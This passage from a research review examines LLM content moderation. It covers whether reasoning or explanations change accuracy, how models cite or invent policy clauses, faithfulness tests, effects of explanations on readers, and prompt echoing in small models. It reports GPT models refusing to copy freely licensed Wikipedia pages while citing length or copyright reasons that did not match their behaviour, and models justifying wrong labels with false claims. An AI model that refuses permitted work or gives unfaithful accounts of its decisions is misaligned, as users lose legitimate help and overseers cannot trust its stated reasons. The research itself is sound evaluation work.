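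The largest losses in accuracy on moderation tasks occur in general-purpose models. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off. In the first task, the models read 1,400 texts and listed every category that applied from a fixed list of twelve, each with a one-line definition. In the second, they judged 2,000 texts under four different sets of rules. Each set forbade only the behaviour it named, so a general insult was allowed in computer-game tournament chat but forbidden in shop reviews.

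| Task and measure | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories: F1 over all labels | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fixed categories: share of true labels found per harmful text | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fixed categories: share of safe texts left alone | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Changing rules: average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

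With reasoning on, both models missed more of the true categories in the first task and flagged more safe texts, so a change in strictness cannot explain the drop in accuracy. Dong and colleagues suspect that long reasoning draws a model away from the literal rules, and they recommend switching it off for rule-based moderation. Their second task does not fit that account well. The literal wording matters most there, since the rules may permit what a model would normally flag, yet DeepSeek did better with reasoning on.

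DeepSeek's 15-point loss may also overstate how much reasoning hurt its accuracy. DeepSeek was one of three models whose votes decided most of the correct labels, with people deciding only when all three disagreed. If it voted with reasoning off, the labels would favour that mode. GLM, which had no part in the labelling, lost 5 points. The prompt for the first task also asked for an explanation of under 20 words after the labels, whether reasoning was on or off. The experiment therefore measures the effect of hidden reasoning on a label-first answer, not the effect of asking for an explanation.

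Tests that turn reasoning on and off therefore do not show what effect a prompt line asking for an explanation would have. They also do not test OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when the prompt requires a rationale. Dong and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models because they so often returned no usable answer. In the first task, the larger model failed on 58.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 91.9%.

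### Evidence from other classification tasks

Most comparisons of all three ways of asking involve tasks other than moderation, but one study, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025), includes a moderation task. Elbakian and Carton asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to support their labels with quotations from the text they were judging. They drew 300 items from each of five datasets, and every prompt in the table below included solved examples. Each cell gives GPT-4's accuracy, then Gemini's.

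| Dataset | No explanation | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.777 / 0.703 | 0.790 / 0.728 | 0.743 / 0.690 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.893 / 0.892 | 0.897 / 0.885 | 0.861 / 0.874 |
| Scientific claims | 0.843 / 0.820 | 0.870 / 0.837 | 0.833 / 0.841 |
| Comparisons of medical treatments | 0.809 / 0.767 | 0.870 / 0.839 | 0.888 / 0.831 |
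| Health claims | 0.733 / 0.787 | 0.835 / 0.809 | 0.783 / 0.819 |

On personal attacks, both models were slightly more accurate than with no explanation when they gave the label first, and slightly less accurate when they gave the quotation first. GPT-4 gave a valid quotation for all 300 comments in the explanation-first run, so its figure covers all of them, but its loss of 3.4 points is only about one standard error. Human annotators had marked most of what GPT-4 quoted as evidence of an attack when its label was correct (precision 0.85), but little of it when its label was wrong (0.18). This suggests that a model that has to quote evidence before it decides may find some in a harmless comment.

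Explanations seemed to help most on the two medical datasets, which have the longest documents. With the explanation first, GPT-4 gained 7.9 points on treatment comparisons and 5.0 on health claims, and Gemini gained 6.4 and 3.2. Elbakian and Carton think that asking for evidence helps more with longer documents, which makes sense if quoting leads the model to the relevant passage.

The largest of these gains is uncertain because the explanation-first accuracies count only the items for which the model gave a valid quotation. On treatment comparisons, GPT-4 gave 159 correct and 20 incorrect labels with valid quotations, which leaves out 121 of the 300 items. Without an explanation, it labelled about 243 of the 300 correctly, so asking for the explanation first lowered its accuracy if it labelled fewer than about 84 (69%) of the missing items correctly. Gemini's 3.2-point gain on health claims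 is the best supported, because only one item is missing, but it is again about one standard error. Label-first prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on health claims by 10.2 points to 0.835, which is not a possible score out of 300, so some items are probably missing there too.

Elbakian and Carton conclude that overall it does not matter whether the label or the explanation comes first. However, they report that GPT-4 did significantly better with the label first on three of the five datasets, with no significant difference on the other two.

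ChatGPT was less accurate at judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative when it also had to explain its answer. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, report 92% accuracy with no explanation, 88% with the label first and 85% with the explanation first. The explanation was unusual in that the model had to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1 for its contribution to the sentiment. When it only had to list the most important words, accuracy was lower still, at 83% with the label first and 80% with the explanation first.

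Huang and colleagues used only 100 sentences, so the drop from 92% to 85% is about one and a half standard errors. Even if the drop is real, it may be weak evidence about explanations written in ordinary sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for single words cannot capture what makes a review positive, and that a model does worse when it has to base its label on those scores. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (2025) tested reasoning in ordinary language on three datasets and found that chain-of-thought prompting had little effect.

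The model can matter as much as the task. Ye and Durrett tested whether four models from 2022 or earlier could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task resembles deciding whether a post falls under a rule.

| Model | No explanation | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
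| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

When the models gave the explanation first, InstructGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points, while that of its successor, text-davinci-002, rose by 6.5. The gain is less certain than the loss because text-davinci-002's accuracy varied by several points with the choice of solved examples. Its accuracy also rose on both of the other tasks, which required combining two facts from a passage. Ye and Durrett could not explain why it behaved differently from the other models, since OpenAI had not described how it differed from InstructGPT. Because these models are old, the results are useful mainly as a warning that a finding about explanations in one model may not apply to the next.

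### What counts as a label-only answer

Each of these comparisons depends on the model writing no reasoning when asked for only a label, but newer models often write some even when the prompt forbids it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off or minimised the thinking mode of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then added increasingly strict instructions to give only the answer. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed near 85% however strict the instruction. On questions where the model had to write its own answer, mostly mathematics, the strictest instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled.

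Before the extra instructions, only 5.15% of the yes-or-no answers contained a visible step of inference, and afterwards 0.12% did. Even if every answer that lost its reasoning had changed from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only about five points, so the steady 85% doesn't show that yes-or-no decisions need no reasoning. The more informative finding is that models rarely write reasoning for such questions unprompted.

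Lei and colleagues also tried a stronger method on four of the models. They started each reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket to make the model answer immediately. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83.85% to 74.66%. The format may explain part of this drop, because some models left the bracket empty or unclosed, and later corrections did not count. Even so, a service that uses constrained decoding to force an immediate label might see a similar drop.

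A study's conclusion about the benefit of explanations can depend on whether it asks the model for a bare answer or forces one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting in 36 models against both baselines. The most accurate model gained 2.7 points over its answers when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points over answers that the researchers started for it and cut short after a few words. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. A moderation study that forces label-only answers, rather than asking for them, may therefore overstate the benefit of an explanation.

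### What accounts for the disagreement

The table shows the change from the label-only result, in percentage points of accuracy or F1. "Working-out first" means the model reasoned before answering but was not asked for an explanation.

| Task | Order | Model | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, policy in prompt | Label first | FLAN-U-PaLM | +1.9 | Mittal and colleagues |
| Four Google policies | Keywords after the label, in the examples only | PaLM 2 (two sizes) | −0.3 to +1.3 | Thomas and colleagues |
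| Personal attacks | Label first | GPT-4; Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.3; +2.5 | Elbakian and Carton |
| Personal attacks | Explanation first | GPT-4; Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.4; −1.3 | Elbakian and Carton |
| Standard safety tests | Working-out first | Two-mode guard model | −0.1 | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| Supplied policies | Working-out first | Two-mode guard model | +1.3 | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| Standard safety tests | Working-out first | Llama-3.2-1B; T5-base | −0.1; −7.1 | Na |
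| Twelve fixed categories | Working-out first | DeepSeek-v3.1; GLM-4.5 | −15; −5 | Dong and colleagues |
| Changing rules | Working-out first | DeepSeek-v3.1; GLM-4.5 | +5; −2 | Dong and colleagues |
| Film-review sentiment | Label first | ChatGPT | −4 | Huang and colleagues |
| Film-review sentiment | Explanation first | ChatGPT | −7 | Huang and colleagues |
| Treatment comparisons | Explanation first | GPT-4; Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7.9; +6.4 (many items missing) | Elbakian and Carton |
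| Relation between two sentences | Explanation first | InstructGPT; text-davinci-002 | −15.0; +6.5 | Ye and Durrett |
| General yes-or-no questions | Visible reasoning suppressed | Six models from 2025–26 | Little change | Lei and colleagues |

The best explanation for the disagreement is how much the model has to find or work out before choosing a label. Reasoning first tends to leave accuracy unchanged or lower it when the model judges something familiar, such as an insult, an unsafe request or a good review. It helps more often when the answer is somewhere in a long document or depends on a rule that departs from common norms. Na similarly expects reasoning to help moderation where policies take several steps to apply or combine several rules. He cites *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2025), a meta-analysis in which Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting brings large gains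 almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks.

The best evidence that reasoning does relatively better when the rules are less familiar comes from studies that gave the same models both kinds of task. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's score by 15 points on the fixed categories and raised it by 5 on the changing rules. It lowered GLM-4.5's score on both, but less on the changing rules. The two-mode guard model's score did not change on familiar categories and rose 1.3 points on supplied policies. For the separately trained guard models, the gains were 0.9 and 3.3 points. The number of possible labels cannot explain this pattern. Nadgir and colleagues' theory predicts that extra steps help most when there are many possible answers, but the fixed list had twelve categories that could occur in any combination, while the changing rules had only two possible answers, allowed and forbidden.

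The order of the label and explanation has a weaker effect. In all four comparisons on simple tasks (personal attacks and film reviews), the label-first prompt scored 3 to 5 points higher than the explanation-first one. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, and neither order was consistently better on the medical datasets. The exceptions to both patterns come from differences between models, such as InstructGPT and its successor.

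For the gardening forum, this suggests that reasoning first would add little to the decision about Marta's phone number, which the model can easily recognise. It might help more with the greenhouse swap, where the model has to decide whether a rule about sales covers an exchange. These are still predictions, because none of these studies made a policy harder to apply while keeping the posts and the model the same. None isolated the effect of asking for a free-text explanation when a model applies a service's full written policy, either.

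## Explanations that invent or misstate the policy

A model can choose the right label and still give a false reason for it. It might correctly flag the post with Marta's phone number but cite a ban on advertising that isn't in the gardening forum's rules. An accuracy test would count this answer as correct because it checks only the label.

### Five errors

The post "Marta has tomato seedlings to give away. Ring her on 555 0142." breaks only rule 3, which forbids posting another person's address or phone number. A model could explain its label wrongly in at least five ways.

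| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A clause that does not exist | allowed. The policy permits phone numbers when their owner agrees. |
| A real clause widened or misquoted | violates. Rule 2 forbids offering goods or services. |
| A real clause that does not apply | violates. The seedlings are free, but rule 2 forbids offering goods for sale. |
| An invented fact about the post | violates. The member is charging for seedlings, which rule 2 forbids. |
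| An explanation that contradicts its label | allowed. The post gives Marta's phone number, which rule 3 forbids. |

An explanation invents policy content only if it cites a nonexistent clause or widens a real one. Explanations with the other errors can still report the policy accurately. Three of the five outputs have the correct label, so counting wrong labels would miss them. An explanation can also cite the right rule but exaggerate the severity of the breach.

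### How the errors arise

The wording of an explanation depends on the model's training as well as on the prompt. Once the model has written "Rule 3 forbids", the forum's policy makes it likely to continue with "posting another person's address or phone number". But the model has probably also learned from many other privacy rules, some broader and some with exceptions. For example, the social network Bluesky forbids sharing contact information only when this is done "without authorization", according to the guidelines in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* The model could therefore add an exception for authorized sharing to rule 3, or widen "address or phone number" to "personal information".

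Direct evidence shows that training can outweigh the supplied policy, though it concerns labels, not explanations. The same researchers tested Llama Guard 4, a guard model trained on its own fixed list of harms, on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its place. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was built from, reached 0.44. On other posts, the guard model often failed to label targeted insults "rude", even though the policy in its prompt required it. A model that follows its trained rules when it labels posts may also do so when it explains its decisions, but the experiment did not test that.

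Models can also cite policies when the prompt contains none. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes because it contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, and the page on the Weinstein effect because its allegations could be defamatory. Some refusals by GPT models cited copyright policies, although Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its text with attribution.

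GPT-4.1 blamed length in 69.8% of its refusals, including one for the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. This was its most common reason and the easiest to check. The model repeated pages longer than that one more than 380 times. When the researchers cut refused pages to 19,000 characters, about the median length, it still refused some of them as too long. Dai and colleagues therefore do not assume that the stated reasons are accurate. Chance accounts for some of the inconsistency, since GPT-4.1 repeated 5.55% of the pages on some dates and refused them on others. And because OpenAI does have content policies, the model did not necessarily invent a policy when it mentioned one in a refusal. The length refusals are better evidence that a model can give a stock reason that does not fit its own behaviour.

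The order of the label and the explanation also matters. A model that writes the wrong label first then has to justify it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models defended wrong answers with false claims. Suppose the model has labelled Marta's post "allowed". An accurate account of rule 3 would contradict the label, while an invented exception for consent would support it. The model can avoid the contradiction only by misstating the policy or the post. Putting the explanation first removes this pressure, but a misread fact early in the explanation can then lead to the wrong label.

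A prompt can require a model to quote a clause that the policy doesn't contain. Most posts are allowed because no rule forbids them, so there may be nothing to quote. The Bluesky researchers nonetheless told models to quote text explaining why an allowed post was allowed, and not to use the definition of the "no moderation" label. A model that follows such an instruction may have to quote a clause about something else.

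### Measuring the errors

An exact-match check is the simplest measurement. Software collects every passage the explanation presents as a quotation and searches the policy for it, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The result is the share of quotations that appear in the policy.

This check finds made-up and altered quotations, but it cannot test a paraphrase. It can also pass a quotation that misleads by stopping early. "Do not offer goods or services" exactly matches part of rule 2, but without the words "for sale" it forbids giving seedlings away. Requiring whole sentences would solve that problem, but the model could still leave out the next sentence, which permits giving things away. The check also raises false alarms, for instance when a model joins two separate passages without changing their meaning.

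A person or another model must then judge whether the clause covers the post, because Ranucci and colleagues found that a model can supply a quotation and still choose a category that does not apply. If the judge sees only the post and the quoted clause, an invented clause that fits the post will pass. To find all five errors, the judge needs the post, the full policy, the explanation and the label.

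| Error | Exact-match check | Judgement of whether the clause covers the post |
|---|---|---|
| A clause that does not exist | Catches a quotation, misses a paraphrase | Catches it if the judge looks for the clause in the policy |
| A real clause widened or misquoted | Catches changed words, misses paraphrases and quotations cut short | Catches it if the judge reads the whole clause |
| A real clause that does not apply | Misses it | Catches it |
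| An invented fact about the post | Misses it | Catches it if the judge checks the fact against the post |
| An explanation that contradicts its label | Misses it | Misses it unless the judge also compares the label |

Judges may also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

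A high agreement rate between two judges can be only a little better than chance. Suppose each judge accepts 80% of a model's citations. By chance, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

### What models cite in ModerationBench

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* analyzes in unusual detail which parts of a policy the models cite. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025 in four equal sets.

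| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, with equal numbers from each month | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels such as "rude" and "threat" | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations such as universities and news outlets | 0.0% |

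Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.813, which indicates they usually read the label definitions the same way.

The full policy in the prompt had about 3,000 words and 177 rules: 11 label definitions, 88 rules from Bluesky's community guidelines and 78 more detailed rules. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules its moderators use, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft many of the 78 from the documentation of an image classifier Bluesky uses. The models flagged fewer posts when the policy was more detailed, but the citation analysis used only the full policy.

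For that analysis the researchers chose the moderated posts, on which the models disagreed most. After a model had chosen its label, they asked it for an explanation and exact quotations, and told it to state only its justification and not to describe its reasoning. The answers therefore show how a model justifies a label, which may differ from how it chose the label.

The models cited only part of the policy. Gemma4, an open model from Google, never cited 89 of the 177 rules (50.3%), and Alibaba's qwen3.5 never cited 84 (47.5%). Both left the same 71 rules uncited. Two commercial models left similar shares uncited, 46.9% for gemini3.5 and 47.5% for gpt5.6. Many of the guidelines concern matters such as copyright, impersonation and evading bans, while the nine labels in this set cover sexual content, violence, self-harm and abuse. Even a perfect moderator would therefore have left many rules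 uncited, so these figures don't show that the models overlooked half the policy.

The researchers then compared how often gemma4 and qwen3.5 cited each rule. Rank correlation is 1 when two models put the rules in the same order of frequency and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.82 for posts the two models labelled alike and 0.58 for posts they labelled differently. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models cite the rules in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ, was 0.08 for the first group of posts and 0.36 for the second. For gemma4 and gemini3.5, the correlation fell further, from 0.87 to 0.48.

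Some of this drop is almost inevitable, because if one model labels an image "porn" and the other labels it "sexual", each will probably cite the definition of its own label. The models also disagreed on only a minority of posts, so the citation frequencies for those posts are noisier. The figures show that citations vary with labels, but not whether the models' reading of the rules determined their labels or their labels determined which rules they cited. The models wrote the quotations after the labels, but all four can reason before they answer and may have considered the same rules then.

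The researchers do not report how many of the quotations were verbatim, so the study gives no rate of invented clauses. Some of the quotations they print differ slightly from the policy. The definition of "rude" covers "rude or impolite content, including crude language and disrespectful comments", but in one example gemma4's quotation has only "crude language and disrespectful comments". The researchers may have shortened it to fit their table. If the model shortened it, an exact-match check would reject the quotation even though the clause exists and still applies.

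A model can also apply a genuine clause to the wrong rule. One post argued that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma4 labelled it a threat. Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and quoted, with small changes, a sentence allowing harsh content that makes a substantive criticism. That sentence is a note to the rule on rudeness. The note to the rule on threats has different exceptions, for hyperbole, dark humour and fiction. Qwen3.5's label may still be defensible, since the post could be hyperbole, but the sentence it quoted does not settle whether the post is a threat. A judge would have to find the sentence in the policy and check which rule it belongs to in order to notice this.

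Such cases were hard to judge. Two of the researchers examined every disagreement between gemma4 and qwen3.5 and chose which model had the better label and which had better support in the policy for its own label. Their kappa for agreement was 0.27 on the labels and 0.25 on the support, far below the 0.813 for labelling the posts. These cases were hard by design, since the two models had already disagreed on them. But a study that relies on one judge to decide whether a clause applies could report quite different error rates with another judge.

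### Why a correct quotation may not be the cause

An explanation can pass both checks and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might flag Marta's post because it sounds like an advertisement but quote rule 3 as the reason. Detecting this requires changing the input and seeing whether the label changes.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models only on whether their explanations describe what drove their answers. Even an explanation written after the answer can do this.

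Researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question to see whether it changed a model's answer. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the new word. In one question, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must say whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. When the researchers added "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, but this was true in both versions and so cannot account for the change. Similarly, a rule quoted correctly in a moderation explanation may not account for the label.

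Scoring such a test is harder than it looks. A model could mention every influential word by repeating the whole question each time, which would tell the reader nothing. A better score also counts how often explanations mention words that had no effect. Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. The correlation between influence and mention is

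φ = √k × (T − F) ÷ √[(kT + F) × (k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of influential words and 10% of the others. The correlation is 0.70 if half of the inserted words are influential but 0.23 if only 1% are, even though the explanations are no worse. Influential words were about that rare on one set of questions, where only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a score that does not depend on k. They ask for explanations of several lengths, plot T against F for each length, and measure the area under the curve. The score ranges from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. With a single length, it equals (1 + T − F) ÷ 2, which is 0.85 in both versions of the example.

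Within each family of models, the larger ones scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy on the questions. This is encouraging for services that use large models, but the questions tested common sense and involved no policy that a model could misquote. The score also counts only whether a word appears in the explanation, so a model could get credit for mentioning "greyish" without saying that it mattered. The researchers add that such tasks give an accurate model little incentive to hide how it decided, so the results may not hold where people would object to the true reason.

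A similar test could show whether a rule affects a moderation decision. If the forum deletes rule 3 from the prompt and the model still flags Marta's post, the model did not need rule 3 to reach that label. It may be applying a privacy rule from its training or misapplying another forum rule. If the label changes to "allowed", rule 3 influenced the original label, though other features of the post may have mattered too.

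Another approach keeps the input unchanged and tests whether a model's later answers are consistent with its reasons. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 models and Ministral-8B say whether texts were toxic and list their reasons. They then showed each model its own list and asked whether more reasons were needed. For texts the model had called toxic, they also asked whether each reason was enough by itself. For texts it had called non-toxic, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were enough.

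The models' first explanations looked plausible, but their follow-up answers were often inconsistent with them. Llama-8B accepted its list of reasons as complete for about 40% to 60% of the texts, yet it added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B accepted its list only three times across all five datasets. The largest model, Llama-70B, was more consistent about its whole list, which it accepted for more than 90% of the texts, but not about the separate reasons in it. It usually denied that any one reason was enough, scoring between 0.06 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 for treating single reasons as sufficient, while Llama-8B scored between 0.34 and 0.38.

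These answers count as inconsistent only if one toxic element is enough to make a text toxic, as Mothilal and colleagues assume, but several mild insults might be toxic only in combination. The assumption suits a written policy better, because breaking one of the forum's three rules is enough for removal. The scores also rely on software that compares the meanings of sentences, and the researchers did not check the scores against human judgements. Even a perfect score would not prove that the stated reasons had caused the label, since a model can be consistent about a false explanation. Still, the results suggest that asking a model of this size to confirm its own reasons is a poor way to verify them.

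### What explanations do to readers

False explanations matter more if readers believe them. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested this with 100 tweets and 2,400 paid online workers in the United States. They had GPT-3 write one explanation arguing that each tweet was hateful and another arguing that it was not, so one of the two always supported the wrong label. In some versions, GPT-3 argued step by step. Readers then rated each tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

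| Explanation shown | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both arguments, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |

Short explanations for the wrong label moved ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. Step-by-step explanations for the wrong label had smaller effects, and neither effect was statistically significant. Showing arguments for both labels left the averages almost unchanged. But each pair of step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with these pairs did not scroll to the end.

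The study's best-known figure, that explanations led readers to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, is weaker evidence than the averages. Wang and colleagues showed each tweet to three readers with an explanation and three others without one, and counted it as misclassified when the two majorities differed. One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me". Readers who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Readers who saw an explanation that it downplayed Nazi ideology rated it 4, 1 and 4, which reversed the majority. Two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation, especially since the original annotators had disagreed about half of the 100 tweets. The researchers did not measure how often that would happen, so the 20% includes an unknown amount of ordinary disagreement.

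Readers who know the subject may be harder to persuade. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained its labels for abusive language. The participants then read model-written explanations and answered again, and their ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. When asked which error they had seen most often, four named faulty logic, three named vagueness and two named hallucination (invented content).

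The survey used small models that are now old (the base versions of FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters), so it is weak evidence about current models. The participants also rejected 38.55% of the reference explanations, which the researchers had built from human annotations with a fixed template. Some of the disappointment may therefore be with the form of the explanations rather than the models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that 11 of the 15 experts wanted explanations that made sense to a human reader, while only three wanted them to reflect the model's own reasoning. Most of the experts would therefore have accepted a useful but unfaithful explanation.

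Good explanations can help professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the policy rule at issue, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and tagged, for example as the target of an attack. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds. Showing the rule saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, and most said they looked at the rule only when in doubt.

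The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on the 10% of posts with deliberately wrong explanations, but wrong explanations did sway the online workers. The moderators already knew their policy, and most of the explanations they saw were right, whereas the GPT-3 explanations shown to the online workers argued for a fixed side each time. Experience may protect moderators from invented clauses, but users who receive a statement of reasons usually lack that experience.

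The study also found that experienced moderators worked faster when the explanation pointed to the words that broke the rule, but gained nothing from seeing the rule itself. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that Google's raters made fewer errors when a model highlighted relevant passages. But the tags in the Snapchat study came from human annotators. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use a model because the best one available for the task had an F1 of only 53%, and they expected its many wrong explanations to hide the benefit of correct ones.

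## Why smaller models repeat the prompt

Some explanations contain no argument to check. When a prompt asks why Marta's post breaks the rules, a small instruction-tuned model may write out the forum's policy, repeat the instruction, or copy the post. It may also start with a usable sentence and then repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit. "Small" here means having up to about 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

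### Measuring repetition

A simple measure of repetition is the share of an explanation's five-word sequences that also occur in the prompt. A text of n words has n − 4 five-word sequences. The table shows this share for three possible explanations of Marta's post.

| Explanation | Sequences found in the prompt | Share | Share without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not offer goods or services for sale. You may give things away. | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |
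| "Do not post another person's address or phone number" forbids this, because the post gives Marta's number. | 5 of 13 | 38% | 0% |
| The number is private. The number is private. The number is private. | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% |

The first explanation is entirely copied. The second is good and scores 38% only because it quotes the rule it relies on. If it stopped after "forbids this", it would score 71%, and a service with a 50% limit would reject a correct but short explanation. The software should therefore remove any marked quotation that matches the policy and count the sequences in what remains. If nothing remains, the explanation should count as repetition.

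Some legitimate borrowing has no quotation marks. "Rule 3 forbids posting another person's address or phone number" still scores 2 out of 6, so a person has to read the borderline cases. The score can also miss loops, as the third explanation in the table shows, because a loop need not contain any words from the prompt. Finding one means counting how often a sequence recurs within the explanation.

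### Copying from the prompt

Language models contain attention heads, which are components that draw on earlier tokens. Some of these, called induction heads, copy text by matching the latest tokens to an earlier occurrence and raising the probability of whatever came next there. Once a model has written "Do not offer", an induction head can match those words to rule 2 and make "goods" more likely. Each copied word makes the match longer, so the copying tends to continue.

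Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this account on small instruction-tuned models. They counted a response as an echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt. In one test, they took 128 prompts that had not produced echoes in screening and forced each answer to start with the prompt's opening tokens. Gemma 3n echoed the prompt 16.1% of the time after two forced tokens and 39.9% after five. In another test, on prompts prone to echoes, they disabled the 16 attention heads that copied most strongly. Gemma's echo rate fell from 4.97% to zero, whereas disabling 16 random heads left it at 4.65%. The other five models nearly stopped echoing too.

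This is strong evidence that copying heads keep an echo going, but it is less clear what starts one. Okulska and colleagues conclude that memorised text does not explain echoes well. In the OLMo family of models, the first five words of 32.63% of the echoed prompts appeared in the public training data, compared with 9.38% of the other prompts, but the gap was much smaller for SmolLM (26.33% and 17.97%).

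An explanation of a moderation decision often has to begin with words from the policy, which may give the copying heads the start they need. A long policy also offers more passages to copy. But both points are inferences, because the echo experiments used short prompts with no policy in them, and the researchers chose or built many of those prompts to provoke echoes. Their measure would also miss a model that copied one rule from the middle of a long policy. Shortening the policy as a precaution could also increase over-flagging, as less detailed versions of Bluesky's policy did in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

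Making a model attend more to its instructions can make it repeat them. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this by strengthening the attention Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave to its instructions. The model followed an order to write in French more reliably, but in a separate test the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. That test forced the model to write to a fixed length, and much of the repetition was filler after the model had finished its story. Some repetition may therefore begin when a model has finished its answer but keeps writing.

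Small models also copy false content from the text they receive. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters passages in which the correct answer had been replaced with a wrong one. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted error and only 4.3% were correct. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models still answered 41.6% of these questions, and asking them to reason about it first lowered that only to 37.8%. Copying a name from a passage is normal in question answering, so this failure differs from reciting a policy. In moderation, it might lead a model to repeat a member's claim that "this is not an advert" as if it were a finding, but Setiawan did not test that.

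### Loops at low temperature

The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which makes labels reproducible but can make a model repeat the same text over and over.

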